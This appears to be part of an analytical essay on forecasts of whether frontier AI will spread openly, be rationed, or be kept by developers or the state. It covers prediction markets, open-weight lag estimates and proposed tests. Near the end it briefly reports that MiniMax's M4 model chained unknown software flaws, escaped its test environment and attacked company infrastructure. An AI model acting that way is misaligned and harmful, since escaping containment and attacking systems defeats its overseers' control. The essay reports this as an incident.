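Nobody has put a number or a date on the claim that money will eventually matter more than skill, or on most of what the five groups of forecasters predict. Some narrower questions have probabilities, and nearly all of these questions are about open-weight models, because anyone can test those models.

### Forecasts with a number attached

*Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model*, by the forecasting service FutureSearch, gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will rank first on a major index for a total of at least 91 days in 2027. A day tied for first counts as half. It gives a 35% to 45% chance that an open-weight model will reach outright first place at all, which none had done on a broad index by mid-2026.

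Together these figures imply that an open-weight model that reached first place would have roughly a one-in-three chance of leading for the required 13 weeks. That is plausible, because past leaders kept first place for a median of about seven weeks, and if leads end at a steady random rate, 28% last at least 13 weeks. A second spell at the top could make up for a short first one, but companies with far more computing power would be trying to retake first place.

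The estimate also seems to predate Kimi K3. FutureSearch put the best open-weight model nine points behind Claude Fable 5, but by 17 July Kimi K3 was three points behind, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Open-weight models' failure to lead in 2027 would be weak evidence against wide diffusion, because they could stay three months behind indefinitely and still bring most abilities to most people.

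Manifold's market *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* stood at 75% in April 2026, which is odd because estimates of the best open-weight models' lag in 2026 range from about one month to ten. One commenter objected that "remain" assumes a gap that doesn't exist. Another took "one year" loosely to mean that open models won't trade places with closed ones every other month, and added that the companies have their models internally for some months before release. Traders who read the question differently would bet on different things. Only 16 people took part, trading 765 units of play money, so the 75% is very weak evidence.

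Metaculus, a forecasting site, had more participants but similar trouble with wording. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covered several years and drew forecasts from 126 people. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 question more than two months before January 1, 2026. The yes for 2025 depends on a generous definition of "frontier", since DeepSeek V3, released days before January 2025, was 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

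The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has the participants and careful definitions that these questions lack. But its published highlights from late 2025 and spring 2026 contain no forecasts about open-weight models, restricted release or government control. The closest forecast is about AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. To count, the system must be on sale for no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A company could therefore use AGI in house for years before the forecast came true.

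### An open model at the frontier by 3 December 2026

The date given in one forecast about access has already arrived. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found that the lag of the best open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the lag, extended about six months into the future, reached zero around 3 December 2026.

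On that day the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been available since early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The Chinese developer MiniMax unveiled its new flagship, M4, on the same day, but M4 did not make the prediction correct. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that MiniMax admits M4 is well behind the best models from outside China. The company hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, once safety reviews are complete.

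The date was partly a joke, and Dborin gave good reasons to doubt it. He repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks and found that open-weight models' average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. Coding explained most of the difference between the two results. On the coding index, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other tests the lag had grown moderately. Interconnects reached a similar view, judging it more likely that the overall index misrepresented the frontier than that open models were closer than ever.

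The fitted line was also sensitive to its endpoint. In yaroslavvb's figures for the same index, a line from DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 reaches zero in September 2026, but a line from V3 to GLM-5.2, released two months after V4 Pro, reaches zero in March 2027. The method also gives no reason to expect a follower that learns from the leader to keep gaining at the same speed once there is little left to copy.

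In July the prediction still looked reasonable, with Kimi K3 three points from the top. Closed developers then released a series of stronger models, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That score can't be compared with Fable 5's 60 in July, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. The newer Fable 5.1 scored only 53 on one revised version. Raschka avoided this problem by using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate scale designed for comparing models released years apart. Dborin used a different scale, so the comparison is slightly inexact, but a three-month miss is too large for that to matter much.

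Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report in which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used METR's time horizons to estimate that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in the summer of 2027. But METR estimates that the frontier's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and at that rate the gap would grow.

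### How well forecasters did on 2025

Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions about AI in 2025. Most had heard about the survey through the organisation AI Digest, and half expected machines that could do every human job by 2030, so they were more confident of fast progress than most people.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
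| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well but did much worse on revenue and public concern. Their revenue forecasts started from an out-of-date figure, but Epoch thinks the typical forecast would have been at most about $19 billion even with the right one. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

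Epoch says the Cybench forecast was too low because many respondents overestimated how reluctant developers would be to report high hacking scores, which they expected to bring scrutiny. In 2026 developers instead advertised such scores when they announced restricted models. Who gets AI depends heavily on what companies find it worthwhile to disclose and sell, so forecasts about access should have wider error bars than forecasts of benchmark scores.

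LEAP's experts have been too cautious even about benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025, though on a set of only 15 problems. The following spring, the experts expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software task AI could do with 80% reliability would be 3.4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was at 3.1 hours before that survey closed. A forecast of who will have access may therefore be tested sooner than the panel expects if it depends on AI first reaching some level of ability.

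### A test for each of the five forecasts

Few of the forecasters gave thresholds, so most of the numbers below are suggestions, marked with an asterisk.

| Forecast | What it predicts | What would count against it | Where to find the data | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread to nearly everyone | On private tests, the best open-weight model is less than four months* behind | The lag on private tests stays above 12 months* for a whole year | Private tests by government institutes and independent evaluators | End of 2030* |
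| Rationing in stages | More than half* of new frontier models go to vetted users at least a month* before the public | In two successive generations*, everyone gets unrestricted use before the next model reaches vetted users | Release announcements, access rules, price lists | End of 2028* |
| Developers keep the best | A leading developer uses its best model widely for more than nine months* without selling it | Customers get every leading model within four months* of wide internal use, even after AI does most of the research | Evaluators inside the companies, reports to regulators | End of 2030* |
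| State command | The US government has its own AGI project, probably a joint venture with the companies | Officials still only inspect, delay and buy what companies develop on their own | Laws, budgets, contracts, filings by listed companies | End of 2028, Aschenbrenner's date |
| Ability over access | AI assists less than 20%* of US work hours, and most small firms that could buy the best models use them little | AI assists more than 40%* of work hours, or most firms with under 50 staff* run part of their main business with agents | Surveys of workers and businesses | End of 2030* |

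On private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for, open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months in 2026, so the lag would have to fall a long way to meet the threshold. If the lag stays above the threshold, that would be stronger evidence against the commercial case for open models than against the theory of fixed budgets. Under that theory, the gap in text prediction could keep growing until 2032, based on the oldest estimate of how performance improves with computing power.

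The nine-month threshold for internal use is about three times the wait for a Mythos-class model. Some earlier waits were nearly that long, such as the seven months for GPT-4, so the test also requires wide use inside the company. A model that is unused or still in development gives its owner no comparable advantage. The model must also be the developer's best, because otherwise a company that sold its second-best model every few months would seem to be keeping nothing back.

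The 20% threshold for work is slightly above the 18% that LEAP's median expert expects in 2030. Firm size matters because small businesses rarely negotiate special terms. If most of them quickly start using agents in their main business, ordinary paid access must be enough, and the need to reorganise can't be as great an obstacle as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Counting every firm that "uses AI" wouldn't show this, because the count would include a shop whose owner occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot.

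As part of his rationing forecast, Leicht expected the successor to Mythos Preview to cost more to use, but the price per token has fallen by about two-thirds since April. He could still be right about the price of a finished job if newer models take on much longer jobs. The fair test is therefore the cost of the most demanding job that the best model can finish. Price lists don't include this figure, but an evaluator could measure it each year by recording what it spends on its hardest successful run.

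### Signs that fit several forecasts

A longer wait for the public could mean rationing, secrecy by developers or state command. If banks and software companies are using the model in the meantime, that is rationing. If only the developer's staff have it, that is secrecy, unless officials also decide what the staff do with it, which is state command. Anthropic's pause in frontier releases, announced on 30 November, could be any of the three. The most useful clue will be which outsiders get its next model first.

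More frequent or longer government delays than in 2026 would support the rationing forecast as much as the state-command forecast. Only government control over how a model is developed, such as an official deciding what a company trains next, would favour the state-command forecast over the rationing forecast.

Usage figures for open-weight models are also easy to misread. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, according to Tom's Hardware. Closed providers received 96% of the money spent on models there between May and September 2025. The two figures are from different years, but together they suggest that customers run large amounts of cheap work on open models and pay for closed ones when quality matters. That pattern could occur under either wide diffusion or rationing.

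Rationing may increase the use of open models. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that Washington's unpredictable decisions about Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were pushing customers towards Chinese alternatives. Between May and June, the month of the directive against Anthropic, OpenRouter customers' use of the top American developers' models rose by two-thirds, while their use of the top Chinese developers' models tripled. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that American open models will slowly regain ground in adoption from early 2027. That recovery would show who supplies open models, but not how far those models are from the frontier.

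If a test has a maximum score, the gap between open-weights and frontier models will appear to close as both approach it, whichever forecast is right. Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* is about whether the gap will be at most 7% on one set of public science questions. A commenter pointed out that the answer would almost always be yes once models scored near the maximum.

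Counting restricted models can mislead too. MiniMax plans to sell a cyber edition of M4 only to security research institutions that meet its requirements, but to let anyone download the standard model. Counting the cyber edition would make it look as if MiniMax were rationing access. A test of Leicht's forecast should count only general-purpose flagships and record separately which abilities the public version lacks.

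### Facts that outsiders can't check

The forecasts about developers and the state depend most on information that isn't public. Outsiders usually don't know when a company's staff began to use a model, how many of them use it, or what share of the company's computing power it gets. If developers were keeping their decisive systems for themselves, the public might see only unremarkable product launches and a few surprising scientific results. A lack of public signs that they are doing so is therefore weak evidence against that forecast.

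The missing facts about the state include the text of the August framework, the classified tests that decide which models it covers, and the number of models the NSA has privately turned back. A government project could also begin secretly under existing defence contracts. Very large projects are easier to detect, because gigawatt data centres are hard to hide and listed companies must tell investors about anything that greatly affects their business.

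Open-weight models are much easier to observe, but their future progress is not much easier to predict, partly because outsiders don't know how much these models depend on distillation. AISI measured a shorter lag for open models in cyber capabilities, but cautioned that this didn't predict whether they would repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 later came close to repeating those gains in browser exploits.

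Access and skill are the hardest to separate, because a firm that does little with AI may lack money, permission or know-how. To tell these causes apart, researchers could give one group of small firms a larger budget for the same model, a similar group a less restricted model, and a third similar group training, then compare what each group gets done after a year.

### Events that could change the outcome

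A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the best American model, as happens in *AI 2027*. If it published them, the open-weight lag would fall to zero that day, but the resulting wide diffusion might not last. The theft would support Aschenbrenner's argument that private companies can't protect such systems. Washington would probably demand much stricter security, and the developer might give its next model to fewer people. The lag would then grow again, and within a year or two the public could be further behind than before the theft.

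If the thieves kept the model for themselves, the public tier would not change. Outsiders might notice only that American companies had become more secretive and that officials were more involved, without knowing why. Some companies might instead release more, because there is little point in hiding a model from rivals who already have it.

An attack made with a downloaded model could make either outcome more likely, and GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits show that such an attack is already possible. If criminals used such a model to shut down hospitals, politicians would want to ban strong open-weight models. Interconnects considers bans impossible to implement in practice, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving one to the public at scale. If the United States banned such models, another country would eventually train and publish them.

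A ban by China would be far more effective, since nearly all the strongest open-weight models come from there. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek then stopped publishing, the best AI would be available only from companies that can vet their customers, and governments could press those companies to turn people away. If the three kept publishing after an attack, restrictions on American models of similar ability would lose much of their purpose. The earliest sign would be whether the three published the weights of their next flagship models on time.

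A smaller incident has already changed how one open-weight developer releases its models, though it harmed nobody outside the company. Mediasat reports that while MiniMax was developing M4, the model chained together several unknown software flaws, escaped from its test environment and attacked the company's infrastructure. MiniMax responded by weakening the public version's cyber abilities and reserving the full ones for vetted institutions, similar to the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

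The supply of chips could shift the balance more gradually. M4 is the first major Chinese model since the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips, and MiniMax built it to run on Chinese ones. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* adds that Z.ai and DeepSeek have already trained some models on Huawei's chips. If these chips are good enough for training at the largest scale, American export controls will do much less to keep open-weight models behind. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea expects American models to widen their lead in 2027. If he is right, Raschka's figure of 93 days should be clearly higher by next December.
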